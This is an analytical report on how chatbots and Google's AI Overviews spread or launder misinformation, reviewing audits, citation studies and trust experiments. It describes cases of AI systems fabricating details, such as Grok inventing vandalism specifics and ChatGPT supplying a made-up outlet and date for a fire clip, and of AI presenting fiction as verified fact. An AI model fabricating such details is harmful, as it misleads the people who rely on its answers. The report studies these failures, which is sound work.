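In early April 2024, Elon Musk's social network X began testing news summaries written by its chatbot, Grok. The summaries replaced the list of trending topics for paying users, according to Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News*. Grok used the latest posts to write a headline and a paragraph about each story, and a notice warned that it "can make mistakes". The Columbia Journalism Review links the idea to Musk's hope of building a "real-time synthesizer of news and social media".

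On 4 April, Grok produced the false headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", and X promoted it to users, according to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024). France 24's *Musk’s X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024) describes verified users spamming a false story about an attack, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) attributes the headline to speculation about a possible attack. The speculation was reasonable, since Iran did fire missiles and drones at Israel nine days later. But Grok treated many posts about a possible attack as evidence that it had happened, when they only showed that people were worried. If the spam was the main cause, Grok was also counting copies of one false story.

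Four days after the Iran headline, there was a solar eclipse, and X users joked about where the sun had gone. Grok turned the jokes into the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled", which Gizmodo quoted in *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse*. After an earthquake in New York, Grok also treated as true a joke that the mayor was sending police into the subway to shoot the earthquake before it could strike again.

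Later that month the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game, and X users wrote that he was "throwing bricks", which is slang for missing badly. Grok reported that he had damaged homes in Sacramento with bricks. According to The Decoder, Grok added that windows were broken, authorities were investigating, no one was injured, and Thompson had not yet commented. The story reached number five on the trending list.

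Even a perfect detector of copied posts might not have prevented this error. Many people had watched the same game and could have independently concluded that Thompson had played terribly, so their posts were good evidence that he had. Grok treated them as evidence of vandalism. It then seems to have fabricated the sort of details that usually appear in vandalism reports, in addition to laundering the posts. The summary also made the mistake harder to spot, because anyone reading the posts themselves would have seen that they were about basketball.

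### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

In March 2025, X let all its users call on Grok for free by tagging it in a conversation, and many began using it to check other people's posts. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined how Grok was used when war broke out between Israel and Iran that June. Grok published roughly 450,000 posts from 12 to 15 June. Nearly 130,000 were about the conflict, and almost half of those were about verifying claims or dealing with misinformation.

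An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, got 6.8 million views. The man who posted it dared people to check it with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, its answer contradicted his claim. Other users kept asking Grok about the video, and DFRLab collected 312 answers. Before X displayed a correction, 31% of the answers wrongly identified the video as showing real damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

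This inconsistency helps anyone who wants a particular answer. If each reply independently had a 31% chance of confirming the video, a user who asked three times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one confirmation to show other people.

The correction was a community note, which X users write and rate. The earliest screenshot of it is from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. The note changed most of Grok's answers almost immediately, but people had to write it first. Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few answers still called the footage real.

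Grok cited accurate reports from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek to support its claim that a different AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was real. The reports covered real events in the war but did not show that this video was genuine. Grok was more careful with a viral claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said that it couldn't verify the story.

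A false caption can spread with a picture in much the same way. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested Google Lens, which lets people search with an image, and published the results in August 2025. In Full Fact's *Fact check*, an AI Overview identified an aircraft in a viral clip as the Air India plane that had crashed at Ahmedabad that June, but the clip showed a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024. Full Fact found similar errors with videos said to be from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. When a clip goes viral with a false caption, many of the copies an image search can find will carry the same caption. These copies may look like widespread agreement about what the clip shows, even if everyone is repeating the first person who posted it.

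In February 2026, reporters at the charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards. Over five months, Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Of the 33, 27 concerned pictures or video. The charity doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate.

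Some of the wrong answers included specific details that made them look as though somebody had investigated. People were sharing a clip of a fire near Glasgow's main station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and Grok repeated the claim. ChatGPT matched the clip to footage of a different fire and gave the name of an Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv.

Publishing the fact-checks often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window rejected it afterwards. But two older Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

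OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the images themselves. These are fair objections to treating the errors as typical of what users see. Google also said that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest, but this is a weaker objection. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could already have found the fact-checks, so the result doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

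Chatbots can respond differently to the same fake. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly defended as real an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping, including details of Elon Musk's appearance and the cutlery in his hand. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photograph, and Copilot said it didn't have enough evidence to judge.

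### AI output as proof

People also publish AI output as evidence in an argument, as Daejon Love allegedly did with his screenshot of an AI Overview. A case from September 2025 involved an image. After the FBI released pictures of a suspect in the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, several X users asked Grok to enhance them. Grok altered the man's facial features, according to PolitiFact.

The next day a TikTok user posted one of the altered pictures beside the police photograph of Tyler Robinson, whom officers had arrested. The user pointed out that the chin, nose and mouth didn't match and concluded that the pictures showed two different people. The person in the altered picture didn't exist, so the comparison wasn't the sensible check it would have been with two real photographs. Viewers who saw only the comparison had no easy way of knowing that Grok had altered one of the pictures.

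### How chatbots do once a good report exists

A chatbot's task is much easier once a reliable outlet has published the facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in that situation. On 14 days in February 2026, they collected the day's articles from six BBC news services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day, a language model turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions with five options, 2,100 questions in total. The questions covered details such as the city hosting a round of peace talks or the number of prisoners transferred.

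Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69%. These are very good results for events that the BBC had usually reported within the previous 24 hours. The best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024 on an earlier test of recent news, though that test used different questions.

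Web search accounted for much of the success. On the English questions, models scored 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it, when guessing would have given 20%. NewsGuard blamed search for the rise in false answers in its audits. Both findings can be right, because search brings in whatever the web has on a subject, and the web had good reporting on these questions.

Multiple-choice questions make chatbots look more accurate than they are. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by European public broadcasters, journalists judged more than 3,000 full answers and found a significant fault in almost half and major inaccuracies in a fifth. They also marked the answers on sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, so an answer could get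 the facts right and still fail.

Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors by cause. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. In 38.8%, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it found a different source with different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%. The researchers call such answers "smart wrong", but a few may be wrong only because they disagree with the BBC.

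Dropped qualifiers, such as treating a "proposed" law as "enacted", made up just 1.5% of the errors. But the models picked from five options instead of writing summaries, so the test could hardly detect the loss of hedges that Belem and colleagues measured.

The chatbots also seldom read the story where it first appeared. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, but Claude and both OpenAI models almost never did. The BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages, so systems that comply have to find the same facts elsewhere. They usually succeeded, but the page they found could be another outlet's own reporting or a rewrite of the BBC's, and a chatbot that can't open the original will have trouble telling which.

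Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The study's design may explain part of the gap, because the BBC's Hindi service publishes more local stories and the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States.

Accuracy fell much further when a question contained a false premise. For four days, the researchers altered one detail in questions from the English service and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". They asked each of four models 100 of these questions. The table compares the models' scores on these questions with their scores on the 2,100 ordinary ones.

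| Model | Ordinary questions correct | False-premise questions correct | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

Noticing the false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Grok often chose the right answer without mentioning the mistake, while Claude often pointed out the mistake and then chose a wrong option. In a real conversation, Claude's failure would probably do less damage, since the user would at least learn that something was wrong with the question.

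Some of the alterations were small. One question was what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", which published the plan. The BBC had given a figure of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that answered 53% failed. The number was right, but the answer would leave the user believing that the Heritage Foundation had supplied it.

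These results look much worse than NPR's, in which chatbots debunked foreign propaganda about three quarters of the time. The two tests used different models, scoring and kinds of falsehood. NPR asked about stories that were already circulating, some of which fact-checkers had probably examined. Suzgun and colleagues had just invented their errors, so nobody had written a page correcting them. Nobody will have written a correction either when someone mixes up two details of a story that broke an hour ago and asks a chatbot about it.

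## How often do AI answers rest on unreliable or missing support?

Audits built around known falsehoods test AI systems on difficult questions, so they don't measure how often AI answers in general are poorly supported. To measure that, researchers collect thousands of answers on many subjects and check how credible the cited sites are, whether the cited pages support each claim, and whether the answer is true.

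An answer can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two. Suppose the Brisk 2 heater needs a 15-amp fuse, and its new owner asks a search engine which fuse to buy:

- The summary gives 15 amps and links to an anonymous forum post with the same figure. The answer is true and the page supports it, but the source is weak.
- The summary gives 15 amps and links to the manufacturer's manual, which doesn't mention fuses. The answer is true and the source is good, but the page doesn't support the claim.
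- The summary gives 25 amps and links to the manual, which contains a misprint. The source is good and the page supports the claim, but the answer is false, and the fuse she buys may let the wiring overheat.

Only the answer based on the forum post could be laundering, and it would pass checks of both support and truth.

### Are the cited sites better than ordinary search results?

Two large studies disagree about the credibility of the sites that Google's AI Overviews cite. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that AI Overviews cite significantly more low-credibility sites than ordinary search results do, while *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that they cite more credible sites.

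For 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States. They entered 55,393 searches through an automated browser and got AI Overviews for 7,583 (13.7%). Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. About half of the searches were about sport.

The researchers scored sites with PC1, a domain rating from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the sites linked on the same first pages of results. About 14% of the AI Overviews' links led to user-generated content, a much smaller share than among the ordinary results. Even so, YouTube was the site they cited most, while Facebook was third and Instagram fourth.

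The result depends on which ordinary links the AI Overviews are compared with. Xu and colleagues used everything on the first page, about 32 links per search. The AI Overviews' sources scored slightly lower than the top three links alone. An AI Overview therefore offers no better sources to someone who normally opens one of the top links, though it probably does to someone who would have scrolled down to the videos and social media posts.

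Of the domains that AI Overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of search results. These domains do not seem to be worse sources than the cited domains that did appear there, since they scored slightly higher and included much less user-generated content.

Aral and colleagues used fewer distinct searches but collected far more results. They sent the same 11,372 English-language searches to Google from up to 243 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, which produced 2.8 million sets of results. They rated the sites with Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which sorts news sites into high, medium and low credibility, but they counted medium sites as low.

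The studies' dates may explain part of the disagreement. Aral and colleagues finished four months before Xu and colleagues began, and Google moved AI Overviews to a newer model, Gemini 3, in between. The sources also change from day to day. When a search trended again on a later day and produced another AI Overview, Xu and colleagues found exactly the same set of links in only 0.24% of cases.

The searches differed too. Nearly 90% of Aral and colleagues' searches came from three collections of questions that Google, Microsoft and Quora released years before AI Overviews existed. Trending searches are mostly about current events, which established news organizations cover heavily, so Google had plenty of highly rated pages to cite. But the ordinary results would also have benefited from that coverage.

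Xu and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that broad categories like MBFC's miss differences that PC1 captures. Their own check counts against this, because AI Overviews still scored higher, at 0.696 to 0.590, when they rescored the sites with MBFC's ratings for factual reporting. Counting medium sites as low could still have changed the result for Aral and colleagues.

In another check, the researchers limited the comparison to sites that two other sets of ratings also cover. The AI Overviews' lead on PC1 fell from 0.133 among sites that MBFC covers to 0.008 and 0.005 among these sites. One of the other sets, which infers reliability from the links between news sites, put ordinary results ahead, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The PC1 scores stayed the same, so the lead must have shrunk because the comparison included different sites. AI Overviews probably score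 higher mainly because they link less to platforms such as Facebook, rather than because they choose better newspapers.

Both studies also leave out many sites. PC1 covered 60.4% of the links in AI Overviews and 48.6% of the first-page links. Xu and colleagues expect that scoring the rest would widen the AI Overviews' lead, because they consider most unrated sites low in credibility. But the unrated sites include the National Football League's, an excellent source for game dates.

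The gaps are larger in the study by Aral and colleagues, where MBFC had rated only 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. With so few sites rated, the unrated ones could reverse the comparison. For example, if a fifth of all sites were rated, 10% of the rated sites in AI Overviews might be weak, against 8% in ordinary results. But if 10% of the unrated sites in AI Overviews were also weak, against 11% in ordinary results, AI Overviews would have the smaller share of weak sites overall, at 10% against 10.4%.

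Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that Google's AI Overviews leave out both good and bad sites that appear in ordinary results. They ran 11,500 Google searches in December 2025. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the AI Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. AI Overviews cited Reddit and Facebook much less often than ordinary results did, but they also cited Wikipedia, the Cleveland Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health less often. Whether these differences raise or lower the average rating of cited sites depends heavily on which of these sites the rating covers.

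The same researchers asked what hundreds of American politicians were known for. About half of the sources had an MBFC rating. Of those rated, 11.4% in AI Overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search results and 15% in answers from the Gemini model. Nearly all of these had medium credibility. Only 0.5% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had low credibility, compared with 0.2% in ordinary search.

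The most recent evidence on health is less favourable to Google. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and compared each AI Overview with the top five ordinary results. The pages cited in AI Overviews scored lower on four of six criteria, which cover things like author qualifications, references, dates and funding disclosure. AI Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

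That is a loss of quality, though WebMD is much better than an anonymous forum post. ChatGPT's health sources are also mostly respectable. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) reports that over 75% came from established institutions, a group that includes news outlets and Wikipedia as well as hospitals and government agencies.

AI Overviews clearly won only one of these comparisons, the one against every link on the page:

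| Study | Searches and date | Compared with | Measure | Result for AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 searches, 2024 and 2025 | First page | MBFC, about a fifth of domains rated | Less credible |
| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about politicians, December 2025 | First page | MBFC, about half of sources rated | 11.4% medium or low, against 10.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, March and April 2026 | Every first-page link | PC1, about half of links rated | More credible, 0.732 against 0.611 |
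| Xu and colleagues | The same searches | Top three links | PC1 | Slightly less credible |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | Top five links | Six criteria for health pages | Lower on four |

### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Citing a good source helps little if the source doesn't contain the claim. Xu and colleagues had a language model split the AI Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each one with the full text of the pages its Overview cited. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms.

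The other 11% of claims lacked support: 7% did not appear on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages conflicted. For example, one AI Overview stated that NASA's Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. When two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

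The 11% figure is probably too high for the kinds of claims the researchers checked. They did not read social media or video pages, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from AI Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded them, so accurate temperatures and forecasts counted as errors.

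Other researchers found much less support. The New York Times commissioned an analysis from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, including models that check claims against sources. Oumi used questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions compiled by OpenAI (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). In 1,609 AI Overviews from early 2026, the sources supported 67% of the claims. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% made a factual claim without a citation.

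These studies set different standards for support. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi checked claims against only that passage. If a manual gave the heater's fuse rating two paragraphs below the linked passage, Oumi would count the claim as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Xu and colleagues' standard is fairer to the AI system, but Oumi's is closer to what a reader sees after clicking the link.

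Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, the highest rate of any topic. One reason may be that they instructed their model to leave out advice, which is common in health answers. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, for example, a parent whose child had bumped their head asked whether to call a doctor. The AI Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. Xu and colleagues would probably not have checked this sentence.

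The health questions were also very different. Xu and colleagues had only 74 AI Overviews on health, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI uses to test chatbots. These questions averaged 44 words, far more than most people type into a search engine.

About 9% of the health AI Overviews cited no sources. The share was 6.4% for low-risk questions and 17.6% for high-risk ones, such as those about possible emergencies. Questions whose Overviews cited no sources also tended to be longer, so length or complexity might explain the pattern better than risk does.

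Oumi's results suggest that support may have got worse as accuracy improved. The company compared AI Overviews for the same 158 questions before and after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of the 158 questions with a wrong answer fell from 11% to 6%, but the share with a correct answer and at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Among the correct answers alone, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* incorrectly presents the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers.

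The increase is too large to be chance, but the 158 questions are a small part of the full set, because Oumi could use only those for which it had obtained the answer and all the linked passages both times. If the newer model gave more detailed answers, it could also have produced more unsupported claims even if each claim was as likely to be supported as before.

### How accurate are the answers?

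Oumi judged 91% of the 1,609 AI Overviews correct on the question asked. Extra facts in the answer did not count towards this figure, so an AI Overview judged correct could still contain other mistakes. The figure was 85% in the first round of the study, in October 2025.

Google said the study had "serious holes", according to Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. The company objected that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another, that SimpleQA contained many errors, and that SimpleQA's questions were unlike real searches.

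The objection to AI grading is weakest for accuracy, because the grader only had to compare each answer with a known correct answer. Judging whether an answer's sources support it is harder. Webb reports that people checked the model's verdicts on 25 accurate AI Overviews and found few mistakes, but the sample is small.

Errors in SimpleQA's answer key can't explain most of the wrong answers either. Google made a smaller version with checked answers, and Webb points out that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. A faulty answer key might therefore account for about a third of the 9% error rate.

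Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. OpenAI's trainers selected questions that had caused GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to give false answers, so the set is harder than typical searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations remain crucial. The set is also easier than real searches in one respect. Each question has a single undisputed answer, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says that two trainers independently found sources for it. Real users also ask about subjects on which sources conflict or barely exist.

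beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes a New York Times estimate, based on the 9% error rate, that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. If only 13.7% did, as in the study of trending searches, the same error rate would mean about seven million wrong answers an hour. Both estimates also assume that people's questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

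Accuracy was lower on the health questions, where the AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each HealthBench question, with points for what a good answer should contain and penalties for dangerous or misleading statements. A language model graded the AI Overviews. In an earlier set of examples, its grades had matched physicians' grades slightly better than physicians' grades matched one another.

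The low completeness score may be partly unfair, because the physicians wrote the marking schemes for chatbot conversations, and search summaries have to be short. For some questions, the physicians had also listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews for these questions contained such a claim, which is harder to excuse.

A health answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) examined answers about baby care and pregnancy. The vast majority of the AI Overviews omitted basic medical safeguards, according to Agnoli and colleagues' account of the study. Every sentence in such an answer could be true and supported by a reliable source, so none of the three basic measures would reveal the omission.

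### Do better sources lead to better answers?

In the summary of their study, Xu and colleagues describe source quality and support for claims as "largely independent", but they do not report a test of this. If they are right, Google could not fix unsupported claims just by choosing better sites.

The reported correlation (r = 0.313, p = 0.192) is between how often Google showed an AI Overview on each of 19 topics and the share of claims that had support. It doesn't include source quality. Even if it did, a correlation of that size wouldn't prove independence, because with only 19 topics a moderate relationship could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

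Topic averages suggest that claims are better supported in topics where the sources are better. The five topics with the best-supported claims were health, politics, science, business and finance, and hobbies and leisure, and all five had above-average source scores. Technology, shopping, and jobs and education were among the topics with the least support, and all three had below-average source scores. This is weak evidence, since the topics differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare answers that cite better sites with answers on the same topic that cite worse ones.

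The evidence on whether supported answers are more accurate is also mixed. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between support and accuracy in their health answers. In Oumi's data, the sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct AI Overviews but only about half of those in incorrect ones. The difference may come from the questions. The answer to a SimpleQA question is a single fact, so an answer that a page supports is usually right. A health answer contains many statements, and a page can support most of them without covering the point a physician considers most important.

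Answers that cite low-credibility sites aren't necessarily wrong. The Decoder reports that Facebook, the second most common source in Oumi's data, appeared in 5% of correct AI Overviews and 7% of incorrect ones. Many of the Facebook pages may have belonged to the organizations the questions were about.

### How many claims rest on a weak source?

Laundering could occur when a claim is supported only by a weak source. An average score for sources and a separate rate for support can't show how many claims fit that description. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by measuring source credibility and support for the same claims. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Qwen Chat with 100 claims on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues.

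An automated browser asked the assistants about each claim in six ways. Half of the prompts were written as if by a fact-checker who wanted to know whether the claim was true, and half as if by a believer who wanted to confirm it. The researchers then split the answers into individual statements and checked whether the cited pages supported each one. They excluded statements that only reported what other people claimed, so an answer that mentioned a rumour to refute it did not count as endorsing it.

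| Assistant | Rated citations to low-credibility sites | Conversations citing disinformation | Claims with support from any cited page | Claims with support from a low-credibility site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 14% | 83% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 15% | 85% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% | 0.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.1% | 4% | 74% | 1.0% |

How common the problem looks depends on whether one counts citations or conversations. Only 2% of GPT-5's rated citations went to low-credibility sites, but 15% of its conversations included a source of disinformation, because it cited an average of 20 sources per conversation. Most of these sources contributed little to the answer. However, even an average of 1% can include a few very bad answers. Qwen Chat cited low-credibility sites less often than the OpenAI models, but when it did, about 60% of the factual claims in the answer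 rested on them.

The user's apparent beliefs made little difference. GPT-4o's rate of low-credibility citations was 2.7% for believers and 1.8% for fact-checkers, and the other assistants showed smaller gaps or none. All of these differences could be due to chance.

GPT-5 automatically spent extra time reasoning in 58 of 600 conversations. Its rate of low-credibility citations was 0.4% in those conversations and 2.2% in the rest. The extra reasoning may not have caused the difference, because the questions that triggered it may have differed from the others.

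The test was easy in one way, because Vykopal and colleagues took their claims from published fact-checks, and fact-checking sites supplied between 16% and 35% of the citations. The researchers also left unrated sites out of their credibility rates. These rates would probably have excluded Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax, because it was on his personal website, which is unlikely to have had a rating.

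Studies can also misclassify laundered claims as unsupported. On the day of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner before the fight had happened. The AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained the claim. Xu and colleagues did not read Facebook pages, so their method would have counted this claim as unsupported, in the same category as a fabrication. Some of the 11% of claims they counted as unsupported may therefore have come from jokes and rumours on social media.

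## Why do readers believe the answer?

A false claim in an AI answer does little harm to a reader who doubts it, but laundering removes the details that would have made the reader cautious. Psychologists were measuring the effect of such details long before chatbots existed.

### The claim outlasts the warning

For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave college students articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw the same text credited to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. Across four subjects, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, and 7% when they didn't. Both groups learned the articles' facts equally well, so the source's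 name affected only whether they accepted them.

The forum's name beside vanman_dave's rumour about the heater does the same job as Pravda's name did in 1951.

Four weeks after people encountered the claims, those from distrusted sources were as persuasive as those from trusted ones. Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland reported in 1953 that reminding people of the source restored the difference. People had evidently kept some memory of the source but stopped connecting it with the claim.

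In psychology, a sleeper effect occurs when a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. Several later teams failed to reproduce it. Kumkale and Albarracín combined the experiments in 2004 and found that the effect was stronger when people learned that the source was unreliable only after reading the message. AI answers usually put the claim before the link. Someone who reads a warning about a heater, clicks through and dismisses the source as a silly forum thread might therefore half believe the warning a month later, though this is a guess from experiments that did not use search summaries.

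### Do people trust a machine more than a person?

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people assume a machine is objective and accurate because it has no feelings or motives of its own. He calls this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, 160 people booked flights through an online agent and were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human. The people most willing to give them to the machine were those who already believed that machines are more trustworthy. But the experiment tested whether people trust a machine with private information, and those who do may still doubt its medical advice.

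In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults nine answers written by Google's AI, on subjects from gun control to vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score. One group knew that AI had written the text. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary Google snippet, with a statement that AI had not written it.

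Trust was 0.04 points lower with the AI label, whereas the label should have raised trust if the machine heuristic strongly influenced readers. The difference was so small that it disappeared in one of the researchers' checks. The label had a clearer effect on willingness to share the answer with a friend, which was 0.14 points lower.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports a similar result for AI-written dialogues, some of them pseudoscientific. People who recognized that AI had written a dialogue found it no more or less credible than did people who thought a human had written it or weren't sure. The published statistics imply that the study had only about 100 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

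The machine heuristic therefore has little support as an explanation of why people believe AI answers. AI answers can still launder weak sources, because an answer only has to seem more credible than the page it came from. Li and Aral found that people trusted two presentations of the same polished text about equally, but they didn't compare AI answers with weak pages.

### Links reassure people who don't check them

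Li and Aral kept the links in Google's original answers for one group and removed them for the basic AI group. The links raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of the usual spread between people's ratings. The effect was small, but it hardly depended on whether all the links were good.

For seven of the nine questions, the researchers made a second version of the answer with one bad link, which was broken in five versions and led to an irrelevant page in two. The bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. Participants spent about six seconds longer on answers with links, so they didn't ignore the links entirely. But the researchers found no sign that anyone noticed the bad ones, even though they had told participants at the start that some information might be fictitious.

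Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid or invented. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they replaced only one link in each altered answer. More people might have distrusted an answer in which every link was broken.

One of Google's unaltered answers illustrates the danger better. In response to a question about government policy to fight inflation, it listed raising spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for falling prices. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", yet the links still made people trust the answer more.

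The table gives the main results as changes on the seven-point scale.

| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer with links, against one without | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link, against all good links | −0.02 (may be chance) | −0.01 (may be chance) |
| Explanation of how AI search works, against none | −0.01 (may be chance) | +0.01 (may be chance) |
| Colors marking certain or uncertain claims, against none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
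| Only uncertain claims marked, against both kinds marked | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Few users found the information helpful, against many | −0.21 | −0.29 |

A line under the answer gave the percentage of users who had supposedly found AI information on the topic helpful. The researchers invented this figure, drawing it at random from either a high or a low range. Switching from the high range to the low one changed trust more than twice as much as adding links did. The percentage was no evidence of whether the answer was true, and the links could help readers check the answer only if they followed them.

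These findings all concern what people said about answers on a survey page. Li and Aral also report that people spent about one second less on the answers for each additional point of trust, which is weak evidence of carelessness.

### Confident and hedged wording

In the same experiment, Li and Aral used colored text to test the effect of showing doubt in an answer. They marked a claim in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online and in green if a valid source supported it. Some answers had both colors and others only orange.

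Li and Aral's summary states that the marking lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. However, nobody saw an answer with only green marks, and the published figures point to a simpler explanation. Suppose people saw the two versions about equally often, and let m be the effect of an answer with both colors:

m + ½ × (−0.34) ≈ −0.16, so m ≈ 0.01

By this rough calculation, the fall in trust came from the answers with only warnings, and marking both kinds of claim made almost no difference, which is how a sensible reader would respond.

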